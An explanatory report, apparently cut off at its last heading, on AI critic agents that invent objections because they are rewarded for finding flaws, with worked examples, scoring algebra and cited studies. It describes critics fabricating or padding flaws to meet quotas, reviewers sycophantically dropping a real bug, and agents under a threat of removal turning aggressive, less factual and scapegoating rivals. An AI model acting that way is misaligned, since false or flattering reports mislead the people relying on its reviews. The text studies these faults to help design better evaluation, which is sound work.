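# Theatrical disagreement: when AI critic agents invent objections because they are judged on finding flaws

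## What is theatrical disagreement, and where does it occur?

Theatrical disagreement is an informal name for a fault in AI systems that use one language model to criticise another's work. The critic raises objections whether or not the work is flawed, because it is judged on finding flaws. Models now review code, legal documents, scientific analyses and business decisions, but most of the evidence about invented objections comes from code, where running the program can often show whether an objection is correct.

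Suppose a programmer wants a function that takes a list of whole-number exam marks and a pass mark, and returns the share of marks at or above the pass mark, or 0 if the list is empty. Ten lines of Python do the job:

```python
def pass_rate(marks, pass_mark):
    """Share of marks at or above pass_mark; 0 if there are none."""
    if len(marks) == 0:
        return 0
    passed = 0
    for mark in marks:
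        if mark >= pass_mark:
            passed = passed + 1
    share = passed / len(marks)
    return share
```

The function is correct. The programmer now gives it to a language model, together with the requirement and the instruction "find the flaws". The reply might contain these objections:

1. An empty list makes line 9 divide by zero, so the program will crash.
2. The function accepts marks below 0 and above 100.
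3. The loop is clumsy, and a single line using `sum` would be cleaner.

The crash cannot happen, because lines 3 and 4 return 0 before the division. The function does lack a range check, but nobody asked for one. The remark about the loop is a matter of style and doesn't affect what the function returns. The three objections still look like a review, and a programmer in a hurry might change the code to address all of them.

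The example is made up, but real models have raised the same kinds of objections. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements, and sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs. Their category "Overthink Edge" covers unusual inputs that the requirement leaves out or the code already handles. "Added Requirement" covers constraints that the model made up, and "Readability Nitpick" covers style. The example overstates how often models object to style. Among 4,190 mistaken rejections, complaints about style were rare and invented requirements made up 14.1%, while 48.2% broadly claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often with no counterexample. A real critic would more likely have claimed that `pass_rate` miscounts, without giving a counterexample.

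### How a critic agent is set up

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as file search or a web browser, and feeds the results back to it until the task ends. A critic agent's task is to assess or attack the work of another agent or a person.

Designers set up a critic mostly by writing a prompt that assigns it a role, supplies the work and ideally the requirement, and specifies whether to answer with a list of findings, a yes-or-no verdict or a score. They often start the critic in a fresh session, where it sees the code but not the conversation that produced it. sysdesign-wiki's *Adversarial review persona* explains that the agent that wrote the code has accumulated justifications for its choices, and a critic without access to them has to judge the code on its merits.

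This set-up includes a success criterion, meaning whatever decides that the agent has done its job. For the critic of `pass_rate` it is the instruction "find the flaws", which an empty list does not obviously satisfy. It can also be a quota, a score or a reward during training. The prompt in skills.sh's *Adversarial Review*, a published recipe for code review, offers the bug-finding agent 1 point for a low-impact finding, 5 for a medium one and 10 for a critical one. It also instructs the agent to maximise its score and to report even findings it is unsure of. The points are nominally for "real" findings, but no one checks the bug finder's work while it is writing the list.

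### Two kinds of error, and how to count them

If the critic concludes that `pass_rate` needs repair, it has made a false rejection: it has judged sound work to be flawed.

If line 7 used `>` instead of `>=`, a student who scored exactly the pass mark would fail, and the function would be wrong. A critic that approved this version, or returned the same three objections as before, would make the opposite error, a missed flaw. A fair test needs both the correct and faulty versions as a matched pair, because a critic can avoid missed flaws by rejecting everything, or false rejections by approving everything.

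(The published names for these errors clash. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive answer, so a false rejection is a false negative in their tables. Programmers usually treat a reported bug as the positive, and call the same mistake a false positive.)

Critics list objections as well as giving verdicts, and researchers use two further measures for these lists. Precision is the share of the raised objections that are real. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic raised. Suppose the critic of the faulty version lists its three old objections and also spots the `>`. Its recall is 1 out of 1, and its precision is 1 out of 4. On the correct version, its precision is 0 and its recall is undefined because there are no real flaws.

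If a piece of work has *k* real flaws and a quota requires the critic to list *n* separate objections, with *n* larger than *k*, the critic's precision cannot exceed *k*/*n*. A critic that must list ten problems in a function with one bug will be wrong about at least nine of them, however capable it is.

All of this depends on what counts as a "real" flaw. Some programmers would welcome the advice about `sum`. Before measuring a critic, evaluators have to decide whether to judge its objections by the stated requirement, general good practice, or what a human reviewer would think worth mentioning. That choice can change the results a lot.

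### Where critics work: reviewers, debates and committees

In the simplest arrangement, one agent makes something and another reviews it. Anthropic described such a system in March 2026. One agent built a web application in stages. An evaluator agent then clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it on several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any score fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the builder got the critique back. Anthropic also offers a reviewer for research, which checks for citations that don't support their claims and results that no computation produced.

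*From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) reports that "debate" in the research literature means a structured sequence in which each agent reads the earlier contributions and adds its own argument. In some debates, a judge, which can be another model or a person, then decides. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, this is useful because a critic can narrow a large question to one disputed part, which a less capable judge can check. A judge who could never audit a whole program can still read lines 3 and 4 of `pass_rate` and reject the claim about the crash. In the similar skills.sh recipe, an "adversary" agent earns points for disproving the bug finder's claims and loses double for dismissing a real bug, and a referee rules on the remaining disputes. The recipe says the two sides will converge on the truth, but it gives no measurements.

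In a committee, each agent has a fixed role. *Same model, same blind spots* describes Counsel, a decision-support system with an Advocate, a Skeptic, a Red Team (which attacks the proposal), an Operator, an Edge Case Hunter and a Synthesizer. According to sysdesign-wiki, Slack's security investigations pair a group of domain experts with a critic that grades their findings against a rubric.

Real systems mix these forms. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security holes and peer-reviewed one another's findings, while a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. Most people, though, will meet a critic agent in ordinary code review. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has run more than 60 million reviews,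 and over one in five reviews on the platform involves an agent.

### Why designers ask for opposition

Designers moved from neutral requests to "find the flaws" because critics approved too much. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that using a separate evaluator did not by itself remove the leniency. In early runs, the evaluator identified legitimate problems, convinced itself they were minor, and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to revise the prompt over several rounds to get grading they found reasonable. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making the builder critical of its own output.

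Adding more agents does not fix this either if their task is to reach agreement. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a system in which a reviewer examines code, a critic examines the review, and the two exchange text until they agree. In one case, the reviewer approved a code change and the critic raised a concern that the researchers confirmed by hand to be a real bug. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) treats this kind of yielding as sycophancy, meaning agreement that comes from a wish to be agreeable and isn't supported by the evidence.

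So designers push the other way. Their prompts tell the critic to assume that the code has subtle bugs and to find them, instead of just asking for a review. Adding a critic can help. On 105 programming tasks, Qiu and Gill's model solved 77% both without review and with a single reviewer, 75% with two reviewers working separately, and 87% with a reviewer and a critic who responded to each other. This is one model on one modest set of tasks, but a ten-point gain is large.

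The same system also erred by criticizing too much. In another of Qiu and Gill's cases, the reviewer listed one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The exchange with the critic was supposed to filter the review, but the critic endorsed every item and added a speculative bug of its own. An automated judge compared the output with human reviews of the same code and marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

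### What practitioners say about it

People who build these systems know the problem well. The BMad Method, a set of prompts and workflows for building software with AI agents, describes it plainly in *Adversarial Review*. The core rule on that page is that the reviewer must find issues. A reviewer that finds none must stop, then either analyse the work again or explain why. The same page warns users that an AI with these instructions "will find problems - even when they don't exist", and tells them to expect nitpicks, misunderstandings and hallucinations. A human has to decide which findings are real.

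One of BMad Method's review prompts, distributed as a reusable skill, calls for at least ten issues. An earlier code-review workflow set a minimum of three, and its instructions included a reprimand for "NOT LOOKING HARD ENOUGH" if the model reported fewer. In *BMAD code-review workflow needs findings validation step*, GitHub user alexeyv complained that this encouraged padding. In one example, the workflow flagged a list of changed files for omitting a status-tracking file, which was accurate but useless because that file changes automatically with every task.

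The developers have since changed some of this. According to BMad Method's *Changelog*, version 6.0.4 removed a rule that made a different reviewing tool halt when it found nothing, because the rule was "pressuring the LLM to hallucinate findings". This is the developers' own diagnosis, and they give no before-and-after count. By August 2026, BMad Method's *Review a Change* described a stage after the reviewers finish in which the system goes to the place each finding names, checks whether the alleged consequence occurs, and dismisses any finding it cannot confirm.

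Lawyers have encountered the same problem. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026) describes asking chatbots to attack carefully built legal documents. The "weaknesses" they reported were almost always points the document had already addressed, and sometimes points the model had just listed as strengths. Guttenbeil adds that the models admit to inventing the criticism when challenged. This admission is weak evidence, since a model that gives way under pressure might disown a sound objection just as readily. The mismatch between the criticism and the text is better evidence because anyone with the document can check it.

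### One label, two meanings

"Theatrical disagreement" is not an established technical term, but researchers study it, or similar behaviour, under other names. Jin and Chen use the term "over-correction". Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, use "critique-induced confusion" for cases where a critic hallucinates feedback and the agent doing the work accepts it without question. These terms do not mean exactly the same thing. Jin and Chen's models were asked a neutral question, with no demand to find flaws, and still rejected sound work, which shows that a model can do this without any visible pressure to object.

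Counsel also uses the label in a second sense, for two agents that reach opposed conclusions by the same reasoning. Its developers tried to measure this by counting the words that opposing roles share. For example, an Advocate and a Skeptic running on one model might both say that a product launch depends on a single supplier, which the Advocate calls an acceptable risk and the Skeptic calls a fatal one. Neither has invented anything, but both look at the problem in the same way. Counsel's remedy is to put different companies' models in the opposing roles.

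This report uses the term in its other sense, for objections that a critic invents to meet a demand for criticism. This can happen without an opponent, as the lone critic of `pass_rate` shows. The two problems can occur together, but fixing one may not help with the other. For example, a Skeptic from a different company that is told to find ten flaws still has to list ten.

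## How does a manufactured objection differ from genuine disagreement?

A critic would not raise a genuine objection if the work were sound, but it raises a manufactured one whether or not the work is sound, because it needs something to report. An evaluator can observe this difference without knowing what the critic believes, or whether a language model believes anything.

The critic could review the two versions of `pass_rate`, the correct one and the one with `>` where `>=` belongs, in separate sessions. If it warns that students with exactly the pass mark will fail, and does so only for the faulty version, the objection depends on the fault. If it reports a division by zero for both, the programmer can't use that report to tell which version they have.

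### What an objection is worth

With many such pairs, the evaluator can calculate a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{objection given flawed work})}{P(\text{objection given sound work})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the critic is as likely to object to sound work as to flawed work, so an objection is not evidence of a flaw. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of a flaw before the review gives the odds after an objection. If 20% of work is flawed, the odds before the review are 1 to 4.

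Imagine two critics. The eager one objects to 95% of flawed work and 60% of sound work, a ratio of about 1.6. The selective one objects to 95% and 5%, a ratio of 19. After an objection, the odds of a flaw are about 1.6 to 4 with the eager critic and 19 to 4 with the selective one. The same sums are easier to follow as counts:

| Out of 100 pieces of work | Eager critic | Selective critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
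| Objections to the 20 flawed pieces | 19 | 19 |
| Objections to the 80 sound pieces | 48 | 4 |
| Chance of a flaw after an objection | 19 in 67, or 28% | 19 in 23, or 83% |
| Chance of a flaw after no objection | 1 in 33, or 3% | 1 in 77, or 1% |

Both critics catch 19 of the 20 flaws, so they would score the same on a test that used only flawed work. The eager critic is still somewhat useful, because when it raises no objection, the chance of a flaw drops from 20% to 3%. A critic that must always object doesn't offer even that, because it is never silent.

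These percentages are made up, and real false rejection rates have to be measured. The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts objections together or separately. A critic that adds the same two stock complaints to every review has a ratio of 1 if any objection counts, even if it spots the `>` every time. If each objection is counted separately, the stock complaints have a ratio of 1 and the `>` objection has a very high one. The overall ratio matters for a system that blocks work on any objection, while a programmer reading the list needs the separate ones.

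### Trying the test on real agents

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) came close to running this test on a critic whose role was openly assigned. It studied TRUST, a system that assesses political statements using a critical, a balanced and a charitable agent. In 150 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to be critical and also scored each statement's factual quality from −2 to +2. Another model then classified the stance of Gemini's text. The text was critical in all 22 runs with a score of −2, in 78% of the 72 runs with a score of −1, and in none of the 56 runs with a score of 0 or more.

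So an instruction to oppose doesn't always produce opposition. But the critic supplied the factual scores itself. If it wrongly judged a true statement to be false and then attacked it, that run would look like a success. The experiment shows that the critic's text matched the critic's own view of the facts. Showing that the text also depended on the facts would require scores from another source.

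Evaluators often have no matched pair, but they can use a cruder check and ask whether an objection would fit other work equally well. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, applied a similar check to comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They compared the words in about 50,000 comments with the post each comment appeared under and with ten random posts. They report that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their own post. Some of these may have used different words for the same subject, so the researchers also compared meanings. Of the comments with no words in common with their post, 29% were related to it.

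A critic's objection that "this needs better error handling" would fail the same check because it applies to almost any function. The claim that line 9 divides by zero is false, but it would pass because it is specific to `pass_rate`. The check therefore catches only invented objections that are generic.

### False objections with other causes

A low likelihood ratio means that a critic's objections are poor evidence, but it doesn't explain why. We can test whether the success criterion is the cause by changing it while keeping the work the same. The critic reviews the correct `pass_rate` twice, first with the prompt "find the flaws" and then with "report any flaws; an empty list is a perfectly good answer". If the claimed crash disappears from the second review, the demand for flaws produced it.

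If the crash stays in the review, the critic may instead have misread lines 3 and 4, which is an honest error, or hallucinated, for example by objecting to a line that the function doesn't contain. Jin and Chen's results show that false objections can arise without any demand for flaws. A programmer who acts on the review suffers the same harm in each case, but the remedies differ, because a better prompt won't do much for a model that can't follow the code.

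Random variation can look like any of these. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions three times each, in identical, separate calls. Among pairs of answers to the same question, 22.4% disagreed. When the researchers showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers. When they explicitly asked it to reconsider, it changed 16.7%. Someone who had tried only the second wording might have attributed all of those changes to the request to reconsider, which added only 7.9 percentage points. An evaluator of critics needs the same kind of baseline, with several runs for each version of the work and each prompt.

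An openly assigned devil's advocate differs from both a manufactured objection and genuine disagreement. An agent writing under the heading "the case against" isn't claiming that the proposal is flawed, and the reader knows it would have argued against the proposal either way. The same text under "flaws found" would mislead. The open label doesn't excuse invented facts, such as a crash in `pass_rate` that doesn't happen.

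### Lucky objections and trivial ones

Suppose a critic writes "the comparison is wrong" about every function that contains a comparison. This is true of the version of `pass_rate` that uses `>`. It counts towards the critic's precision, and a programmer who looks at line 7 will find a real bug. But the critic would have written the same about the correct version, so the objection is manufactured even though it happens to be true.

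Now suppose the critic reports that students with exactly the pass mark fail "because Python rounds their marks down". That explanation is wrong, but if the critic no longer raises the objection after `>` is changed to `>=`, it was responding to the actual fault, and the objection is genuine.

The advice to replace the loop with `sum` is accurate but trivial. Both versions use the loop and differ in whether they meet the requirement, so the advice applies equally to both and its likelihood ratio is 1. If the pair instead differed in style, with a loop in one version and `sum` in the other, the advice would apply only to the loop. It can therefore be a genuine objection to the style, but it is not evidence that the function is wrong. It becomes theatrical when a critic that would otherwise have left it out lists it as a flaw to fill a quota.

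### Devil's advocates and authentic dissenters

Psychologists have studied whether people can get the benefits of disagreement by assigning someone to disagree. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people who all favoured a low sum of compensation for an injury discussed the case by computer, at a table with partitions between them. The messages each person saw were scripted, and in some groups they included arguments for a high sum. Participants were told either that these arguments were another member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

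Participants who faced a real dissenter considered both sides. Those who heard the same arguments from a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held.

Dissent assigned by an experimenter was less effective than authentic dissent, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who disagreed with the assigned position, and one who agreed with it. The authentic dissenter prompted people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three advocates did.

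Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with a role-player because they can't persuade someone playing a part to change position. This fits the likelihood ratio. Listeners know the role-player would have objected even if they were right, so the objection gives them little reason to doubt themselves.

In other experiments, summarised in Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups using a devil's advocate performed better than groups using methods without conflict. Real differences still seem to work better. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers, groups whose members truly preferred different options were less prone to seek one-sided information than groups with a devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt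 and Frey, 2008) found that groups were less inclined to persist with losing investments when they had both real differences and an assigned advocate.

All these experiments used human groups. If the results also apply to AI critics, a programmer who knows that a critic was told to raise objections may respond like Nemeth's participants and defend the code more firmly, even when the objection is sound.

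The text of an argument may not show whether a model is defending its own position. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models moral and other subjective questions, and kept 145 on which every model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. The models then debated for and against their own answers. They persuaded a judge model more often when defending their own answers. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side each model favoured, it rated the arguments against the model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked more. A polished, forceful critique is therefore weak evidence that the critic would have taken that side unprompted.

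### Does disagreement between models carry information?

According to a more radical argument, disagreement between language models is never like disagreement between people. The argument starts from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. The theorem concerns two rational agents who begin with the same probabilities, see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. If each knows the other's new probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal.

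Genuine disagreement is evidence. Suppose two doctors share the same starting assumptions, but one puts the chance of an infection at 30% and the other at 80%. The first doctor can infer that the second has information the first lacks, perhaps a laboratory result, and should raise the 30% estimate.

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that language models don't meet the conditions for this inference. Two agents genuinely disagree about a claim *A* if

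$$P(A \mid E_1) \neq P(A \mid E_2),$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are what each has observed. Two models with the same prompt have observed the same thing. Their answers differ because their training differs or because each answer is a random sample, and Konigsberg calls this "pseudo-disagreement". On this view, models have no beliefs about *A* to revise, and learning that they differ provides information about the models and none about *A*. In a debate with assigned sides, the instruction alone explains why they disagree.

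Disagreement between models can carry information about the world even if the models have no beliefs. A thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading is evidence about the temperature because the two are correlated. Disagreement between models is likewise evidence of error if the two are correlated, which researchers can measure.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tested how well the probability a second model assigns to an answer separates wrong answers from right ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure scored 0.73 on average, while the answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

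Disagreement between copies of one model can show which questions the model is likely to get wrong. In a larger experiment by Hao and colleagues, a single GPT-4o call answered about 75% of 4,900 questions correctly. On the 1,040 questions where five copies disagreed and the researchers had full data, the copies' average accuracy was 37%. Konigsberg regards the differences between copies as pure noise, but accepts that divergence can indicate a difficult or ambiguous question, which is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

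Some critics also have evidence that the author lacked. For example, a critic that runs `pass_rate` on a list of marks gets a result that the function's author may never have seen.

The argument does hold for critics that must object. If the prompt guarantees an objection, the critic will object whether or not the work is flawed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the reader learns something only by checking the objection's content. This is true whether or not machines have beliefs.

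### Counsel's test of mixed committees

Counsel's developers tested whether agents in opposing roles reason more differently when they run on different companies' models. They ran 150 decision scenarios through committees that used only Claude, only GPT-4o, or models from two or three providers. They then measured the word overlap between the Advocate's and the Skeptic's arguments, leaving out citations. The overlap was 0.74 with Claude alone and 0.71 with GPT-4o alone, but fell to 0.38 with two providers and 0.31 with three.

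Counsel builds committees of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. More seriously, word overlap may reflect style. Counsel acknowledges that two responses can express the same reasoning in different words. Models also have verbal habits. Dietrich found that GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost as a refrain. A useful control would have two Advocates from different companies argue for the same side. If their overlap were also about 0.35, the measure would reflect differences between the companies' models, not the quality of the disagreement.

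The write-up also contradicts itself about what happens when a model is unavailable. It says the role always falls back to another model from the same provider, but in the configuration printed above that statement, the Advocate falls back from Claude to GPT-4o, the Skeptic's main model. Counsel reports fallbacks in 11 of 150 debates, so a few supposedly mixed debates may have had the same model on both sides.

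Counsel's quality scores are better evidence for mixing providers. Three raters who did not know the set-up scored the recommendations for robustness. The single-provider committees averaged 5.8 and 6.1 out of 10, and the three-provider committee averaged 7.5. These scores still don't show that the Skeptic's objections were real. Counsel rejects any contribution without new points and by default requires at least two new points from every role in every round, so a Skeptic that has run out of objections must still produce two more.

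Models from different companies don't reliably make different mistakes either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the same three families that Counsel mixed, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. Gorbett and Jana may have got a useful signal from mixed pairs because all their models were small.

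Studies of models as judges have found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using models from different families did not, by itself, consistently produce different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared as many errors with the model it was meant to complement as one from the same family did. Pairing a model that tended to avoid giving a verdict with one that tended to give one worked better, although this finding comes from only six set-ups.

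### Same reasoning, opposite conclusions

When agents reason similarly but reach opposite conclusions, Counsel treats this as a sign of theatrical disagreement. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) treats the same pattern as a likely conflict of values. If agents describe a case in the same way and still disagree, they may be giving different weight to the same considerations, and a person should decide.

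Their scheme sorts cases into four states by whether the agents' reasoning is similar and whether their conclusions agree. To check it, they gave 600 social media comments to five agents that ran on the same model but had different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each agent voted to keep or remove each comment. The researchers then looked at how much human annotators had disagreed about the same comments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

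| Agents' reasoning | Agents' conclusions | Suggested action | Comments | Human disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Same | Accept, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Same | Accept | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Different | Look for more context | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Different | Send to a person | 76 | 0.78 |

People disagreed more where the agents' conclusions differed. But the gap between the last two rows is small, so the check gives little support to the idea that similar reasoning with opposite conclusions indicates a special kind of conflict.

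Both readings can be right, depending on the question. In the earlier example, a product launch depends on a single supplier. If the company hasn't decided how much risk it will accept, the Advocate and the Skeptic have a real disagreement about values, even with one model in both roles. Testing whether the Skeptic would have objected anyway requires changing the plan, because comparing the two agents' arguments can't establish this. One way is to add a second supplier and run the Skeptic again. If it drops the objection and finds nothing else fatal, its verdict depended on the supplier. If it finds a new fatal risk in every version of the plan, its role explains the verdict better than the plan does.

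## Why would a critic agent invent a flaw?

If a critic's success criterion rewards objections and barely penalizes false ones, inventing a flaw can be a better strategy than staying silent. Simple algebra shows when this happens.

### When a doubtful objection pays

Suppose a critic gains $b$ points when a judge accepts its objection, loses $c$ points when the judge exposes the objection as false, and gets nothing for silence. The judge checks every objection and makes no mistakes. If an objection has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

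$$pb-(1-p)c.$$

Objecting beats silence when this is above zero, which means

$$p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If the penalty for a false objection equals the reward for a real one, the critic should object whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold rises to 80%. If there is no penalty, the critic should report anything with the slightest chance of being right. The skills.sh adversary, which loses double for dismissing a real bug, should dispute a claim only when it is more than two-thirds sure the claim is wrong.

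Researchers apply the same calculation to question answering, where a guess takes the place of an objection. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. The threshold is again 80%, and without the penalty, guessing is always rational. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only when it is 90% sure, because a mistake loses 9 points.

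Real judges miss things. Suppose the judge exposes a false objection with probability $q$ and otherwise accepts it. Even an objection that the critic knows to be false then has an expected score of $(1-q)b-qc$, which is positive when

$$q<\frac{b}{b+c}.$$

When the reward and penalty are equal, a critic gains on average from an objection it knows is false if the judge catches fewer than half of such objections. When the catch rate $q$ is above the break-even point, the critic should object if $p$, its chance of being right, exceeds $1-\frac{b}{q(b+c)}$. The table gives this minimum for several penalties. Where the minimum is 0%, even an objection that is certain to be false at least breaks even on average.

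| Cost of an exposed false objection | Judge catches all | Judge catches half | Judge catches one in five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same as the gain | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times the gain | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | 80% | 50% |

A heavy penalty can partly make up for weak checking. A critic also has more to gain from vague objections, because they are harder to expose. Anyone can disprove the claimed crash in `pass_rate` by running the function on an empty list, but the judge has no specific case to test when the critic says "the algorithm may miscount in some cases".

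### Does the critic do this sum?

The algebra describes an incentive, but it does not show that a model calculates anything or intends to deceive. A model asked to "find the flaws" may list some because, in its training text, a list of flaws usually follows such a request. The model may also estimate $p$ poorly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule, which rewards answering only above a set level of confidence but cannot ensure that the model's confidence matches its real chance of success.

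Models respond to stated thresholds to some extent. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B declined to answer more often when its instructions set a higher threshold and when its confidence was lower. But it gave its confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. Writing a penalty into a critic's prompt might help, but the critic probably won't follow it exactly.

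### Prompts that push a critic to object

Most critics' prompts create an incentive to invent flaws without using a points table, often by assuming that a flaw exists, as "find the flaws" does.

Some designers choose this wording deliberately. For *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) ran debates in which language models answered multiple-choice questions, criticised one another's answers and then revised their own. Pecher prompted each critic to point out "any hallucinations or inaccuracies in facts/reasoning", but not to say whether it agreed with the answer.

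Pecher gives two reasons for leaving agreement out of a critique. It keeps the critique short and limited to the most important feedback, and it makes critics more vigilant by biasing them towards finding errors, "true or otherwise". Pecher expects this bias to benefit the group. The thesis draws on the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason best when each person argues for their own view and others look for weaknesses in it. On this account, a debate among agreeable models fails because the models don't challenge each other's answers enough.

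Every critic gets the prompt, however good the answer is. In Pecher's main experiment, four models answered 100 questions, and each criticised the other three models' answers to every question. That makes 1,200 requests for flaws in each round, even if every answer is correct. None of the thesis's ten experiments compares this prompt with one that asks whether the critic agrees, so they cannot show how much the wording contributed to the results.

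A minimum number of findings adds to the pressure to invent flaws, as does Counsel's rule that every role must add two new points in each round. BMad Method requires findings because, it argues, an ordinary reviewer skims the work, notices nothing and approves it, while a reviewer who has to find something looks harder. It also suggests repeating the review after fixing the first problems, but warns that later passes eventually produce only nitpicks and false findings. A fixed quota would likely have this effect, since each fix leaves fewer real bugs to report.

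A critic also needs an accepted way to report that it found nothing. The algebra above assumed that silence costs nothing, but a rule that sends an empty review back for more work gives silence a cost. If that cost is $s$ points and the judge checks everything, the critic should object when

$$p>\frac{c-s}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a critic agent gains one point for a real flaw and loses four for a false one. If silence scores zero, objecting raises its expected score only when the flaw is more than 80% likely to be real. If silence loses two points, that threshold falls to 40%. If silence loses four, any objection with some chance of being right has a better expected score than silence.

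Designers can let a critic report that it found no flaw without making it lenient. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) includes a prompt that describes the model as a strict mathematics grader. The model should identify the first incorrect paragraph in a solution, or return −1 if every paragraph is correct.

A model may not use such an option even when it has one. The review form for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has an ethics field that accepts "No ethics review needed". *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that GPT and Llama gave this answer for most papers, while Qwen typically wrote about 1,100 characters. Some of that text may have explained why there was no problem, so its length alone doesn't prove that Qwen invented concerns.

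The models also differed in how often they made stock complaints in the fields for weaknesses and suggestions. The researchers searched for phrases that would fit almost any paper, such as a request for more analysis of the model's settings. Llama used them in 9 to 37 of 50 reviews, depending on the phrase, Qwen in 2 to 24, and GPT in 0 to 8. All three filled in the same form, so the demand for weaknesses doesn't fully determine how a model responds.

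Finally, a prompt can give an agent the role of opposing others. A Skeptic that endorses a proposal may seem to have contributed nothing, even without a quota of objections. Such a role doesn't always force an objection, as Dietrich's critical agent showed, but it leaves less room for agreement when the agent must also produce new points every round.

### What competition does to a debate

Critics in a debate may also compete with the agents they criticise. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case of this in *The Hunger Game Debate*. They told each agent that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform", but that the task was still its first priority. They compared this with an ordinary debate without the threat.

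The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4. They answered factual questions that require a long search, drafted research proposals and wrote short persuasive essays. Another model scored their text from 0 to 4 for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own work, and aggressiveness, which meant belittling opponents instead of refuting them. The overall competition score was the average of these four scores.

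The researchers measured accuracy on the factual questions. For the proposals and essays, they extracted factual claims, searched the web for evidence and had a model rate each claim as false, partly true or true. In another version, a "fair judge" commented on the quality of the work after each round.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
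| Factual questions: competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals: competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition increased most on tasks without a single correct answer. Aggressiveness, for example, rose from 0.06 to 1.59 for research proposals and from 0.14 to 1.17 for essays. The fair judge calmed the debates, but accuracy on factual questions was half what it had been under the threat without a judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge may have discouraged the guesses needed for a hard search.

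These results show that a threat in the prompt can make agents more hostile and less factual, but not that agents invented flaws in one another's work. An agent can belittle an opponent whose proposal really is bad, and the factuality score covers every claim in an answer, including the agent's claims about the topic.

Another version of the game comes closer to showing that agents invent flaws. The agents voted on the worst proposal, and the loser left the debate. A model then scored the votes for scapegoating, which the researchers define as deliberately judging an opponent negatively to protect oneself. Between the first and third rounds, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.42 for essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 for research proposals. But the model could only infer why the agents voted as they did, and the researchers did not report whether the criticisms were wrong.

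### Changing only the wording of the request

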